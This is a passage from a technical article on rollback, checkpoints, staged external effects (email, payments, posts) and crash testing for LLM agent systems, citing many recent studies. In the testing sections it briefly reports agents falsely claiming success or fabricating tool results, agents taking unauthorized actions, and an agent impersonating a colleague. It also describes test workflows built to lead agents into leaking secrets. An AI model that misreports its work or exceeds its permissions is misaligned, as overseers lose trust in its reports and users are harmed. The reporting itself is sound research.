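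However, a hand-off checkpoint may be taken after the mistake. In the example, the writer can return to minute 10 and the publisher to minute 25, but the researcher's checkpoint at minute 10 contains the misreading. If the researcher has no other checkpoint, it must return to minute 0, and the total loss rises from 77 to 85 agent-minutes.

Checking a message's contents can stop an error from spreading. In one experiment, Zhou and colleagues checked the evidence at the hand-off and fetched it again if it was incomplete or inconsistent. Success rose from 55.6 to 100 percent for incomplete messages, and from 50 to 100 percent for messages in which an item's identity was corrupted. The evidence had to be fetched from the source because forwarding another copy of corrupted evidence preserved the error. When the same fault also affected the fresh evidence and every other route, all 18 runs in each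 arrangement failed.

A similar check between the researcher and the writer would need to compare the figure with the original source. A check only for missing fields would accept a wrong number with the right format and in the right place.

### Separate branches and Randell's conversations

Agents can also work in isolated branches, each with its own copy of the files. The group merges a branch into the shared version only after checking it. If the check fails, the group can discard the branch, and no other agent has to roll back as long as none of them has used it.

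Undo features in current products do not always keep agents' work separate. In a 2025 bug report about the coding tool Cursor, *In 2.0 undo checkpoint is not agent-independent*, a user described two agents editing different documents. Undoing one agent's changes also undid those of every other active agent up to that point. The tool undid too much, since neither document needed to depend on the other, so this was not rollback propagation. Zheng and colleagues include the problem in the ACRFence paper's survey of 12 agent frameworks, which also lists repeated commits by parallel agents in OpenHands.

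A 2026 report, *Incomplete rollback to the checkpoint when working with subagents*, describes the opposite fault in the same product. Returning to a checkpoint undid the main agent's changes but not those of its subagents, which the user had to remove by hand. The leftover changes could reflect instructions that the restored conversation no longer contained. These are individual reports about particular versions, so they don't show how common either fault is.

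Branches are less useful when agents need to exchange unfinished work. If the writer reads from the researcher's branch before the merge, discarding that branch also invalidates part of the writer's. Randell and Xu look back on Randell's conversations, which allow such exchanges while guarding against the domino effect. Participants save their states when they enter a conversation and exchange messages only with one another while inside it. They leave together after all have passed their checks. If one fails, they all return to their saved states.

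A branch therefore isolates one agent's work, while a conversation isolates a group and lets its members exchange messages. If the researcher, writer and publisher had shared a conversation, the publisher could not have posted the article until all three had passed their checks. However, everyone would have had to wait for the slowest participant, and until then nobody could have used outside information that arrived through another agent. The checks would have caught the error only if one of them covered the figure.

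### Redoing only what depends on a change

Dependency records let a system keep work done after an error if the error did not affect it. *REVISE* (Qi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents a system for cases where a user changes an instruction while agents are already working. The system represents the work as a graph of steps, such as model calls and tool calls, and records which information each step read and which earlier results it used.

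Suppose the user changes the budget in a plan. The system finds the steps that read the budget and follows the graph to every step that relied on their results. It then does the following:

- It stops affected steps that are running and does not start those that are waiting.
- It runs affected steps again if the revised task still needs them.
- It keeps unaffected results and lets unaffected steps continue.
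- It holds back tool effects until a final check confirms that no later change has invalidated them.

If the records are incomplete, the system redoes more work. If it can identify only the earliest conflict, it redoes everything from that point on, and if it cannot identify even that, it restarts the workflow. In all 48 test cases without detailed records, recovery was equivalent to a full restart.

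On an application built with LangGraph, the system made 56 percent fewer model calls than a full restart and 44 percent fewer than redoing everything after the earliest conflict. With another framework, LLMCompiler, the reductions were 41 and 31 percent, but token use fell by only 8 and 6 percent, so the avoided calls were probably short. All 15,939 test runs gave the same result as a run that used the latest instructions from the start.

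In replays of real coding work, the system repeated about 13 percent less work than the method that redid everything after the earliest conflict, but the total time hardly changed. The benefit also depends on how the task is structured. Qi and colleagues examined 20 changes that users had made during real coding sessions. Only six seemed to leave a separate branch of work untouched, while ten mainly called for redoing everything after a certain point. They chose the sessions to cover different situations, so these numbers don't estimate how often each occurs.

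In the example, someone could enter the corrected figure as a change, and the system would mark the paragraph, the draft and the post. The system would need explicit instructions for the post because it cannot reverse a post. A user who changes an instruction also tells the system exactly what has changed, whereas after an error someone must first find the false item. Qi and colleagues tested changes within a running system, not recovery from crashes.

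### Deciding whether a restore or merge is safe

Even if the agents' files and conversations are consistent with each other, a restore can conflict with something the group has already authorized. *When Can Agents Safely Checkpoint, Fork, Restore, and Merge?* (Zheng, Song and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for checking for such conflicts before a fork, restore or merge takes effect. A fork splits the work into two branches that are either alternatives or run side by side.

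In the main example, an agent is buying one laptop for a school. It reserves the budget and saves a checkpoint. The school then approves one purchase, and the agent authorizes payment to supplier R. Next, the agent restores the checkpoint to look at supplier L, and tries to merge that branch into the current work. The restored files show neither the approval nor the payment, so the agent might ask for a second approval or pay L as well.

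The runtime must keep a record that the agent cannot change. It has four parts:

- The structure of the task and the results it still requires
- Which calls refer to the same action, so that a restored request for approval counts as the original one
- What the runtime has already authorized and how far each call has progressed
- Which rules apply to a call made while the fork, restore or merge is taking effect

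Zheng and colleagues proved that a checker missing any one of these parts cannot always give the right answer. For example, if the runtime has a list of every call and authorization but not the links between them, it cannot determine whether a restored request to approve the purchase should reuse the old approval or needs a new one.

The checker works out what the edited task would look like, then lists every way to complete it that follows the rules. It removes any sequence of calls that could make another required result impossible along the way. Removing one sequence can make others unsafe, so it repeats this step until nothing changes. The runtime then allows exactly the sequences that remain. If none remain, it refuses the request and returns a proof that no safe option exists.

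Once payment to R is authorized, no permitted sequence can also pay L, so the checker rejects any edit that requires paying L. It may also reject an edit that only removes an option. If the school asked for both suppliers to remain possible, the agent cannot drop R without the school's authorization, even if buying from L would be allowed.

Two plans that are safe separately can also be unsafe together. Suppose a normal software release requires approval before deployment, an emergency release requires deployment first and a report afterwards, and a task must keep both options open. Allowing deployment first breaks the rule for a normal release, and blocking deployment until approval makes an emergency release impossible, so the checker rejects the combination.

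Zheng and colleagues checked part of the theory in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step of a proof. The Lean proofs cover a finite version in which the calls for each result have a fixed order. They show that the checker accepts an edit exactly when a safe way to continue exists, for two forms each of fork, restore and merge, and that the runtime's guarantees still hold after any finite sequence of later calls. The appendix gives proofs that were not checked in Lean for tasks with more flexible ordering and for the claim that all four parts of the record are necessary.

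In timing tests with 2 to 128 possible results, the checker took at most 54 milliseconds to accept an edit. It can take much longer if many calls can happen in any order, because it may have to list every order. The guarantee requires every tool call to go through the trusted runtime, and the calls the task can make must be specified to the runtime in advance.

The checker protects authorizations and required results but does not verify facts. If the restored publisher tried to post the same article again, the runtime could recognize the action and reuse the earlier authorization, but it would not detect a misread figure in the article.

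### Whether agents suffer a domino effect

No published study appears to have measured a domino effect among language-model agents. The experiments on faulty messages and group discussions measured how errors spread forward, not how far agents had to roll back to remove them. Work on systems such as *AgentRewind* has tested returning one agent to an earlier state. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveys 435 works related to agents that keep information between tasks and describes rollback as the rarest capability.

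The domino effect is probably less common among agents than in classical systems, because an agent's conversation is small compared with the memory of a scientific program, and some frameworks save it after every round of steps. An agent can then often return to a point just before it received a particular message. The risk is greater when agents exchange messages during long tasks but save only at the end.

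Researchers could estimate the effect by running the marking algorithm on logs from real groups of agents. The estimate would be too low unless those logs included what each agent read from shared files and memory.

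## Sending email, paying and posting from an agent that may be rolled back

Rolling back an agent does not undo its emails, payments or posts, and the output commit rule does not check them for mistakes. The designer therefore has to plan for each external effect before the agent produces it.

An agent's run may have few outside effects to plan for. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes a run in a simulated company in which an agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. It changed the name on its chat account to "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply. The agent took 98 actions, but only the new name and the message changed anything outside it. Restoring the agent would have undone neither. An administrator could have changed the name back, but the wrong colleague would still have had the message.

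### Sorting effects before acting

Researchers on automated planning call an action reversible if some sequence of further actions restores the state from before it, according to *POLAR* (2026). With external effects, it is hard to decide what counts as the state. A refund restores a customer's balance, but the bank statement shows both entries, and the customer may have missed a rent payment in the meantime. It is more practical to ask three questions about each effect:

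- Can the agent stage it, by recording what it intends to do and holding it back?
- Can the agent cancel it after asking for it, before it reaches anyone?
- Can the agent compensate for it, with a new action that offsets the first without erasing it?

The agent can then work in this order:

1. List the external effects of the whole task, including those that a service adds by itself, such as an emailed receipt or an alert to followers.
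2. Answer the three questions for each effect, and note any time limits.
3. Do the recoverable work first, such as reading, calculating, editing its own files and writing drafts.
4. Check all the staged effects together, against the task and the current facts.
5. Release them one at a time in a chosen order, and record each one where a rollback cannot erase the record.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* points out that agent frameworks often leave out the record in step 5. The record should also show who approved each effect. Ding and colleagues argue that an agent's outside commitments must stay traceable to whatever authorized them.

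### What email, payment and posting services allow

An email draft is a simple staged effect. According to Google's *Gmail API . users . drafts*, a program can create, change, send or permanently delete a Gmail draft. Nobody else sees the message until the program sends it.

Gmail also waits five seconds by default before sending a message, and clicking Undo in that time turns the message back into a draft, according to Google's *How to undo send in Gmail for up to 30 seconds*. Users can extend the wait to 10, 20 or 30 seconds, but they cannot recall the email after that. The University of Alaska's *Undo Send in Gmail* warns that the feature may fail on a poor connection and may be missing outside the web version. An agent that sends mail through the API should therefore keep the message as a draft until it is sure the message should go out, rather than rely on Undo.

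An agent can compensate for a sent email only by sending another. A correction works well if the first email gave a wrong date, but it can't make a revealed secret private again.

Card payments often begin with an authorization, in which the customer's bank approves the amount and sets it aside, followed by a capture, in which the seller takes the money. A seller who cancels before the capture has nothing to refund. However, an authorization is already a small external effect, because the customer can't spend the money while the hold lasts. The hold also expires, often after about a week, so the agent can't wait indefinitely to capture the payment.

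After capture, the seller can issue a refund, which may take days to arrive and may not recover the processing fee. Some bank transfers are final once the bank carries them out, and the sender can then only ask the recipient to return the money. For these transfers, the agent should prepare the instruction but not send it until every check is complete.

Many websites and social media platforms let users save a post as a draft or schedule it for later. The agent can cancel a scheduled post until it is published. Deleting it afterwards removes the original, but not screenshots, quotations or alerts that followers have already received.

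| Action | Staged form | Last chance to cancel | Compensation | What may remain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email | Draft | Before sending, or within Gmail's Undo window | Correction | The first email in every inbox |
| Card payment | Authorization | Before capture | Refund | Two statement entries, a delay, perhaps a fee |
| Final transfer | Unsent or future-dated instruction | Before the bank carries it out | Request to return the money | The whole loss |
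| Public post | Draft or scheduled post | Before publication | Deletion and correction | Copies, and readers who miss the correction |

### Checking the whole task before releasing anything

Checking each effect separately can miss harm that comes from a combination of steps. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent investigating a service failure. The agent reads log files that contain a secret access key, summarizes them, writes a note and prepares a message for the company chat. Each step is normal for the task, but the message may reveal the key to everyone in the channel.

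Cordon is a layer of software between an agent and its tools that treats the whole task as one transaction. It works in three phases:

1. While the agent works, Cordon applies file changes to a separate copy, called shadow state. The agent sees its own changes, but the real files stay as they were. Messages and other outside actions go into an outbox, together with their destination, an idempotency key and a record of the earlier results they rely on.
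2. When the agent has finished, Cordon checks the file changes, the held actions, the permissions and the links between them. In the example, the links connect the log file to the summary and the summary to the message.
3. If the check succeeds, Cordon copies the changes to the real files and releases the approved actions. Otherwise it discards both.

Cordon uses its outbox to delay committing to a message, whereas the outbox pattern for databases ensures that a message goes out after the sender has committed to it.

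Before releasing anything, Cordon writes a list of the staged changes and held actions. After a crash, the next step depends on how far the task had progressed:

| Progress at the crash | What happens next |
|---|---|
| Prepared, with no sign that any command ran | Cordon cancels the transaction |
| Some commands ran | A person reviews what happened |
| Checks under way | Cordon repeats the checks |
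| Checks complete, release not finished | Cordon finishes if the staged files still match its list, and otherwise rolls back |
| An outside action already sent | Cordon does not send it again without evidence that the first attempt failed |

Chen and colleagues tested Cordon on 45 workflows that each led an agent to break a rule, for example by leaking a secret, changing a sensitive file or deleting many files at once. Without protection, all 45 violations took effect. Defenses modeled on existing products and methods, such as command filters and output scanners, stopped 14, missed 26 and detected five only afterwards. Cordon stopped all 45 before they took effect.

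In one workflow, a cleanup command deleted files only inside a folder the agent was allowed to use, so a defense based on permitted folders would not have blocked it. Cordon held the deletions, counted them and found too many.

The perfect score is weaker evidence than it looks. The researchers designed the workflows around the kinds of risk Cordon checks for, and Cordon's rules helped define what counted as a violation. They built the competing defenses themselves, and used one model and one commercial agent system. All 45 workflows were risky, so they do not show how often Cordon blocks harmless work. On ordinary tasks from two other benchmarks, agents succeeded about as often with Cordon as without it.

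Cordon also controls only actions that pass through it and whose effects it can observe. It could not stop a plug-in from posting directly to a website. Because the rules cover things like secrets and permissions, an email with the wrong date could pass every check.

### Sagas and the limits of compensation

Some tasks cannot hold everything back until the end. Database designers met this problem with long transactions that blocked shorter ones. In *SAGAS*, Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987) proposed splitting a long transaction into a sequence of short ones, called a saga. Each short transaction takes effect immediately, and other transactions can run in between. The database guarantees that either the whole sequence finishes or compensating transactions make up for the part that ran.

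Let *T*₁ to *T*ₙ be the steps and *C*₁ to *C*ₙ the compensations. If step *T*ⱼ fails, the system runs *C*ⱼ₋₁, *C*ⱼ₋₂ and so on back to *C*₁. It doesn't need *C*ⱼ, because a failed database transaction changes nothing. But if *T*ⱼ is a call to an outside service and it times out, it may still have taken effect, so the system has to check before deciding whether to run *C*ⱼ.

*SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) adapts the idea to groups of language-model agents. In its example, agents with a budget of $5,000 book a flight from San Francisco to Berlin, a hotel there, a train to Cologne, a hotel there and a flight home. If the Cologne hotel is full, they cancel the train, the Berlin hotel and the first flight, in that order, then change the plan.

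The cancellations follow each company's terms, and the example allows for fees on the flight. If the airline kept $150 and the railway $40, the saga would have ended correctly, but the traveler would have lost $190. The agents could avoid this by looking up suitable flights, reserving both hotels with free cancellation, and only then buying the tickets.

Chang and Geng tested SagaLLM on planning puzzles, such as getting a family home for Thanksgiving dinner after a delayed flight. In March 2025, they compared it with four language models working alone, some of which forgot constraints or tried to change events that had already happened. The tests involved no real bookings or refunds, so they provide no evidence about how often compensation works.

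*Planarian* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that did carry out compensation, on a database. A proxy between the agent and the database turns each change into a single transaction that saves the old values of the affected rows, makes the change, and records which rows it added or altered. To return to an earlier point, the system restores the old values and deletes the added rows, starting with the latest change. It also restores the agent's files and running programs. In tests on 50 database tasks, all of this added about 3 percent to the running time.

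The method works only if nobody else changes the same data. If an agent raises a price from $40 to $50 and a colleague then sets it to $55, undoing the agent's change would restore the $40 price and erase the colleague's change. The prototype handles only SQL database commands, not email or payments.

Systems differ in how they handle a request with no known compensation. The proxy in Planarian rejects the request before it runs. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) describes a system that instead treats the tool as having no side effects, because rejecting every tool without an undo would block normal work. The paper's example is printing, which has no "unprint" command. Planarian's rule would stop an agent from sending any email, while RAC's would treat an email as harmless. A better rule would allow the email but release it only after the checks.

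If a model is left to choose the compensation itself, it might correct a mistaken $200 charge by sending a $200 bank transfer instead of refunding the original payment. If the seller later refunded the charge as well, the customer would receive the money twice. It is safer for the designer to pair each tool with its compensation in advance.

Even a well-chosen compensation can fail or leave harm behind:

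- The refund service may be down, or the company's account may hold too little money. The system has to keep the compensation on a list until it succeeds, and each attempt needs the same idempotency key.
- Other people can see and act on a saga's early steps. If an agent reserves the last seat and later gives it up, the seat is free again, but another customer may already have booked elsewhere.
- Cancellation terms can change with time. A hotel may charge nothing on Monday and the full price on Friday, so the agent has to record the deadline along with the booking.

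### What waiting costs

If an agent's emails have to include a booking reference, the agent can't hold back the booking. It has to divide the task into stages, releasing the booking first and holding the emails until it has the reference. Once the booking is released, the agent can't completely roll back the task, and a later failure may require a compensating action.

Approval also takes time. In the Cordon tests, the average task took 25.6 seconds without protection. When the system asked for approval of risky actions and always received it, the average rose 23 percent to 31.4 seconds. Those approvals came within seconds, but a real manager may take until the next morning. When the system always refused risky actions, the average fell to 23.6 seconds because the agent stopped earlier.

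The longer an effect is held, the more likely the facts that justified it are to change. A customer may withdraw consent, or a room may become unavailable. The agent should therefore check those facts again just before releasing the effect, but it must decide which changes matter. A withdrawn approval should stop a payment, but a new phone number in the customer's record should not.

Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, compared checks of this kind on 16 infrastructure operations, such as deleting a file or granting someone access. They changed the data after the agent had read it and before its action took effect. Some of the changes made the action unsafe, while others had no bearing on it. The checks had to tell them apart:

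| Action goes ahead only if | Harmless changes that blocked it | Unsafe actions among the expected hazards | Additional hazards missed, out of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing in the system has changed | 100% | None | 2 |
| This record has not changed | 80% | None | 2 |
| The listed safety conditions still hold | None | None | 5 |

The third check is the most convenient, but it protects only against problems someone thought to list. One of the five additional hazards was an expired approval. The listed condition required an approval but not that it be unexpired, so the action went ahead. The first two checks caught the expired approval because the record had changed, but they missed a deletion that had become unsafe because another record now referred to the file.

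For a large payment, the stricter check on the whole record is probably better, because asking for an unnecessary second approval does little harm compared with paying on an expired approval. For a routine reminder, checking the listed conditions may be enough.

The check and the action also have to happen together. When the researchers forced a change into the gap between them, checking first and acting separately was unsafe in 45.5 percent of trials, the same as not checking at all. When changes came at random times, it was unsafe in at most 0.2 percent. Another version, which asked a separate service for permission before acting, was unsafe in 9.1 percent of the forced trials, or one in eleven. Withdrawn permission was one of eleven situations tested equally often, so this check apparently failed every time the withdrawal fell into the gap.

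A database can check a condition and change a record in a single step, but an agent usually cannot ask a bank to confirm that a room is still free before the bank takes a payment. With most outside services, there is therefore a gap between the check and the action, which the agent can shorten but not remove.

The software should also keep its own record of which version the agent read. When the check relied on the version number the model supplied, 4.9 percent of actions were unsafe, because models sometimes gave a number they had not been shown. Explaining why an action was blocked also helps. Agents retried the unsafe action 48 percent of the time when they were told only that the version had changed and were shown a possibly outdated copy of the data, compared with 1.6 percent when they were told which condition had failed and its current value.

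The study used scripted changes and small, openly available models, so larger models may respond differently to these messages. The results for the checks depend mostly on how the software handles the data. Those results come from database operations rather than payments or emails, but a stale approval creates the same problem in all three.

### A deposit, 50 emails and a notice

A venue's agent has to confirm a workshop. It must take a $200 deposit from the organizer's card, email the 50 attendees and publish a notice on the venue's website. In the simplest design, the agent carries out each step immediately. The damage from a crash then depends on the order:

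| Crash after | Charge, email, publish | Publish, email, charge |
|---|---|---|
| First step | $200 taken, nobody informed | Notice public, no deposit |
| 20th email | $200 taken, 20 people informed | Notice public, 20 people informed, no deposit |
| 50th email | $200 taken, 50 people informed, no notice | Notice public, 50 people informed, no deposit |
| Last step | Everything done | Everything done |

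If the organizer cancels after the first step, the agent must issue one refund if it charged first, or a correction to an unknown number of readers if it published first. If the organizer cancels after the 50th email, the agent must also send 50 corrections, whichever order it used.

The order also matters when nothing crashes. If banks decline three cards in every 100, an agent that publishes and emails before charging would produce three false notices and 150 false emails per 100 workshops. Charging first would produce none, because the agent would stop at the declined charge before informing anyone.

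Staging reduces the damage further. The agent places a hold of $200 on the card, writes 50 email drafts and saves the notice as a draft. It then checks that the room is free, that the organizer's approval covers $200 and is still valid, and that the emails and the notice give the same date. After the check, it captures the deposit, sends the emails and publishes the notice. A crash now leaves the following:

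| Crash during | What exists outside | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation or checking | A hold on $200 | Continue, or cancel the hold and delete the drafts |
| Capture | Perhaps a $200 payment | Repeat the capture with the saved idempotency key |
| Emails | A payment and some emails | Find out which emails went out, then send the rest |
| Publication | A payment, 50 emails and perhaps a notice | Look at the website, then publish if necessary |

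The 50 emails are 50 separate external effects. If the agent records each email after sending it, a crash leaves at most one in doubt. A restarted agent may send all 50 again if it was only going to make a single record at the end. A sent message normally leaves the drafts folder, so the agent can check which drafts remain. It should send those saved drafts rather than ask the model to write new ones, which might give a different time or price.

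After the capture, finishing is usually better than turning back. Finishing takes at most 51 more actions, all prepared and checked, while turning back means a refund and perhaps dozens of corrections. The agent should turn back only if the facts have changed, for example because the organizer has canceled. It must then stop the remaining emails before it starts compensating. If the agent has only been restored to an earlier checkpoint and now proposes a different deposit, the replay-or-fork rule applies, and the agent needs explicit permission to depart from the recorded payment.

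The notice comes last because the agent can send a correction to 50 known people but can't identify everyone who has read a web page. Other tasks may justify a different order. If the notice warned that the building was closed because of a gas leak, a delay could do more harm than a mistake, so the agent should publish it first.

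## Testing whether recovery works

A system whose recovery design looks sound can still pay an invoice twice. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) treats a diagram with a checkpoint and a restart arrow as a hypothesis about the running system. Testing that hypothesis requires stopping the system at chosen moments, letting it recover, and comparing its external effects with what the task required.

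### Choosing when to crash

A test that kills a process "about two seconds into the step" hits whatever happens to be running then. The gap between an effect and its record may last milliseconds, so most such crashes miss it. Jarmak recommends pausing the process at named points and killing it there:

1. Before it sends a request
2. After it sends the request, but before the outside service acts
3. After the service acts, but before the reply arrives
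4. After the reply arrives, but before the process saves the result
5. After the process saves the result

A step with several external effects needs a separate set of crashes for each effect. Saves need to be crash-tested the same way. *Revision-Consistent Code Context for Agents That Edit Their Environment* (2026) describes a test that killed a program at five different points while it was saving one change. The test was run 30 times per point on each of two software projects. A trial passed only if the kill had ended the process and the recovered answer matched one built from scratch.

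The tester should write down the expected result before the crash and run the same task without a crash for comparison. The restarted process must get only information it would have in normal use. Testing a naive version that restarts without checking for earlier effects also helps. That version should produce duplicate effects when the crash comes after the service has acted, and if it doesn't, the test is probably broken.

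### Keeping the ledger outside

To test whether a system recovered correctly, the tester needs a ledger at the receiving end that lists every effect. *Machine-Checked Dual-Write Recovery from a Commit Log* (2026) proves that the recovering system's own records can be identical whether or not the receiver acted, so the tester cannot rely on those records alone.

A correct final answer does not prove that recovery worked either. *Nexus* (2026) crashed an agent just after an outside service had carried out the third of six stages. It ran 24 trials across four recovery methods, and every trial eventually produced exactly the right output. The trials needed 144 external effects, but the service recorded 174, which is 30 too many.

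The ledger needs testing too. *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) compared database snapshots from before and after each recovery. The first version of the snapshots skipped large tables, so shopping carts never seemed to change. Trofimov and Novikov found the fault by checking whether the snapshots showed changes they knew had happened.

### What to measure

| Measure | How to obtain it |
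|---|---|
| Duplicated effects | Match each ledger entry to a required effect and count the extras |
| Missing effects | Count required effects still absent after all delayed requests have finished |
| Untracked effects | Look for outside changes that the system's own records do not cover |
| Work lost | Add up the process-minutes that recovery undid or repeated |
| Processes rolled back | Count every process that returned to an earlier state, including those that had not failed |
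| Output delay | Time each output from production to release, with and without crashes |
| False success | Compare each report of completion with the ledger |

Totals can hide errors. If the venue's agent emails one attendee twice and another not at all, the ledger still shows 50 emails.

Developers easily miss untracked effects because they test the effects they have thought of. The platform in *Agent Mesh* (2026) prevented duplicates for one kind of action that its developers had listed, but the researchers measured a duplicate of a kind nobody had listed. Unprotected effects there included software installation, database writes and calls to model providers.

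A search for repeated requests also misses much of the harm. Trofimov and Novikov studied naturally occurring failures in AppWorld, a set of simulated personal apps that agents operate by writing code. Sometimes the code failed after some of its changes had taken effect, and the agent continued from there. In 30 of 143 such cases, the recovery left lasting harm, an estimated rate of 24.6 percent after weighting. Two thirds of the harmful recoveries duplicated an effect. The others deleted the user's data or made a new mistake, such as ordering the wrong product. A rule that flagged repeated calls found 75 percent of the duplications but only 41 percent of all harm. Nearly all the confirmed cases came from the shopping app, and few involved 2026 models, so the rate may not apply elsewhere.

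Task scores often miss such harm. Trofimov and Novikov cite earlier work in which the scorer of τ²-bench, a benchmark for conversational agents, accepted a run with a duplicated refund. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 models on 201 email, calendar and ticket tasks and found unauthorized actions, such as contacting the wrong person, in 15.2 percent of runs. The rate differed by a factor of 4.7 between models that completed similar shares of tasks.

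An agent's own report cannot replace a check of the ledger. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) reports that false success accounted for 75.8 percent of AppWorld failures among agents that announce when they have finished. Language models used as judges often missed it because they took the agent's confident closing message as evidence of success. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) reports that in 6 to 26 percent of runs with a tool fault, the agent confidently gave a result it had never obtained.

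### Doing the task and recovering from a fault

If an agent fails a test with a fault, it may have recovered badly or may never have been able to do the task. Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *UndoBench*, separate the two by running every task twice from the same starting conditions, once normally and once with a fault. They calculate the recovery rate only from pairs in which the normal run succeeded:

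recovery rate = pairs in which both runs succeeded ÷ pairs in which the normal run succeeded

One program checks the final state, and another checks the history of external effects for duplicates and omissions. The main study used 12 workflows, two small Llama models and 2,880 pairs of runs. In each faulty run, the service carried out a request but the acknowledgement was lost. Agents completed 83.5 percent of the normal runs, but the recovery rate was 46.7 percent. With naive retry, in which software repeated a failed call up to three times, 53.3 percent of trials produced a duplicate. Attaching idempotency keys reduced this only to 45.4 percent, because just three of the 12 workflows used services that recognized them.

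The researchers then tested two larger models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2. With keys, the recovery rate was 33.2 percent using the original services and 97.2 percent when every service discarded duplicates. The second setup produced no duplicates in 960 pairs. In most of the 21 remaining failures, the model provider had returned an error or an invalid response before the agent made any tool call.

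The timing of the fault mattered as much as the method. On four workflows, the same two models had these recovery rates:

| Method | Fault before the change | Fault during the change | Fault after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive retry | 77% | 0% | 43% |
| Idempotency keys | 77% | 0% | 46% |
| Check, then retry | 77% | 26% | 75% |

A half-finished change needs repair, and repeating the request won't repair it, even with an idempotency key. In one workflow, an interrupted Git command left behind a lock file that blocked every later attempt.

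The scoring favors doing nothing when unsure, because the fault always came after the change. On seven of the 12 workflows, the check-then-retry method could not check whether the change had happened, so it did nothing and scored 100 percent on all seven. If the request itself had been lost, doing nothing would have left the task undone.

### Judging the decision as well as the outcome

Liu, Liu and Lu (2026), in *RetryBench*, avoid this problem by testing each decision against every situation that fits the evidence. A request times out, and a lookup that may be out of date finds no effect. The agent makes one choice, and a simulator works out what follows in three cases:

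| Choice | Original request failed for good | Original request will still take effect | Original request took effect but is not yet visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retry with the original key | One effect | One effect | One effect |
| Retry with another key or none | One effect | Two effects | Two effects |
| Do not retry | No effect | One effect | One effect |

Let *W* be the set of situations that fit the evidence. The rule for a retry is then:

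retry permitted ⇔ the original key protects it ∨ for every *w* ∈ *W*, the original request has ended without an effect

A retry with the wrong key breaks this rule even if it happens to succeed.

In 960 of the study's 1,728 decisions, the prompt included the rules for keys and the original key. Some prompts also included a second key that did not belong to the request. GPT-5.6 Luna reused the original key in 39 of 40 decisions when the second key was labeled "Alternative key string", but in only 10 of 40 when it was labeled "Candidate recovery key". Eleven of those 40 "Candidate recovery key" decisions used the wrong key, yet each still came out right by luck in one of the three cases, which a score based only on outcomes would have counted as a success.

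Counting only duplicates would also be misleading. When the prompt described the second key as unrelated and not a recommendation, Luna caused no duplicates, but it reused the right key in only 22 of 40 decisions and left the matter unresolved in the other 18. GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra chose correctly in all 40 decisions with each of these wordings.

The other 768 decisions offered no key. Two models retried 17 to 27 percentage points less often when "retry" came first in the list of choices. The study covered four software tasks, with the models' reasoning turned off and only one decision per test. Waiting brought no new information, so these results, unlike LIMBO's, don't show how an agent would behave over a longer recovery.

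### Preventing duplicates and finding out what happened

Xu (2026), in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, removed parts of an agent runtime to see what each contributed. The full runtime saves an action before sending it, attaches a key that the target service recognizes, and uses read-back after a crash, which Xu calls reconciliation. The study injected ten kinds of fault in 7,513 trials on Windows and the same number on Linux, with a separate record of effects at the target. These are the main results for each platform:

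| Version | Repeated effects | Effects with no completion record | Outcomes left unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full runtime | 0 of 200 | 0 of 170 | 0 of 100 |
| Without reconciliation | 0 of 200 | 100 of 100 | 100 of 100 |
| Without the action ledger's functions | 0 of 300 | 170 of 170 | 0 of 100 |
| Each of three simpler runtimes | 117 of 200 | 100 of 100 | 34 of 100 |

Without reconciliation, the target still discarded repeats, but the runtime could not determine whether its action had taken effect. An operator would have seen 100 unfinished tasks and no duplicates. Removing the ledger's four related functions together reduced successful recoveries from 300 of 300 to 200 of 300, so the result does not show which of them mattered.

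The full runtime handled about a seventh as many operations per second as the simplest one. It marked an action as complete only if there was saved evidence. When Xu made writes of that evidence fail, 75 of 100 actions remained unresolved.

The study is narrower than its large number of trials suggests. The trials reused 96 model responses from 24 cases, and Xu's own runtime and target service ran on one machine. The results show clearly how these mechanisms interact, but not how often each failure would occur in practice.

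### Faults these tests leave out

UndoBench injects one fault per run, but a real process can crash again while it is recovering. Jarmak cites tests of stream processors in which the effect of a crash changed as crashes accumulated, so one successful restart is weak evidence that the next will succeed. A crash can also leave several requests unanswered. *Call-Level Revision Contracts for LLM-Authored Workflows* (2026) shows that if an operator retries all *k* of them, up to *k* effects can happen twice. A test with a single request would find at most one duplicated effect.

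None of the three studies restored one agent while others kept working, so they do not measure how far rollback spreads. Zhou and colleagues disturbed messages between agents, and *MA-Mesh* (2026) describes a test that can also stop agents and combine several faults in one run. A replaced worker may still be running, so Jarmak recommends testing whether the target rejects a late request from that worker.

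All three studies also used simulated services, and a real service may handle keys less reliably. *Scoring Recovery-Time Agent Security* (2026) describes one that checks each new request only against completed requests. If the original is still pending, a repeat with the same key passes the check, and both requests take effect. Keys also work only at the service that recorded them. *Keep the Process, Change the Supplier* (2026) tests this by restarting a process so that it tries a different supplier first.

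### A test plan for one payment

Suppose a process has to pay a $100 invoice through a bank that accepts idempotency keys. It saves the key and payment details, sends the request, saves the bank's reply and reports the invoice as paid. The tester runs a simulated bank with its own ledger and kills the process at seven points:

| Crash point | Process's record and bank's ledger at the crash | What recovery should do | Sign of failure |
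|---|---|---|---|
| Before saving the key | No record, no payment | Start the payment normally | No payment, or two |
| After saving the key, before sending | Pending, no payment | Send the request with the saved key | A new key, or a report of success without a payment |
| After sending, before the bank pays | Pending, no payment yet | Repeat the request with the saved key | Two payments once the delayed request arrives |
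| After the bank pays, before its reply arrives | Pending, one payment | Repeat the request and get the original reply | A second payment |
| After the reply arrives, before saving it | Pending, one payment | Repeat the request and save the reply | A second payment, or a record that stays pending |
| After saving the reply, before reporting | Paid, one payment | Report without contacting the bank again | A new payment request, or no report |
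| After reporting | Paid, one payment | Nothing more | A new payment request |

Every run should end with one $100 payment to the right recipient, a record marked as paid and a report that matches both. The process's own record is marked "pending" at four of the crash points, but the bank has paid at only two of them.

The tester should then add harder cases:

- Kill the process again during recovery.
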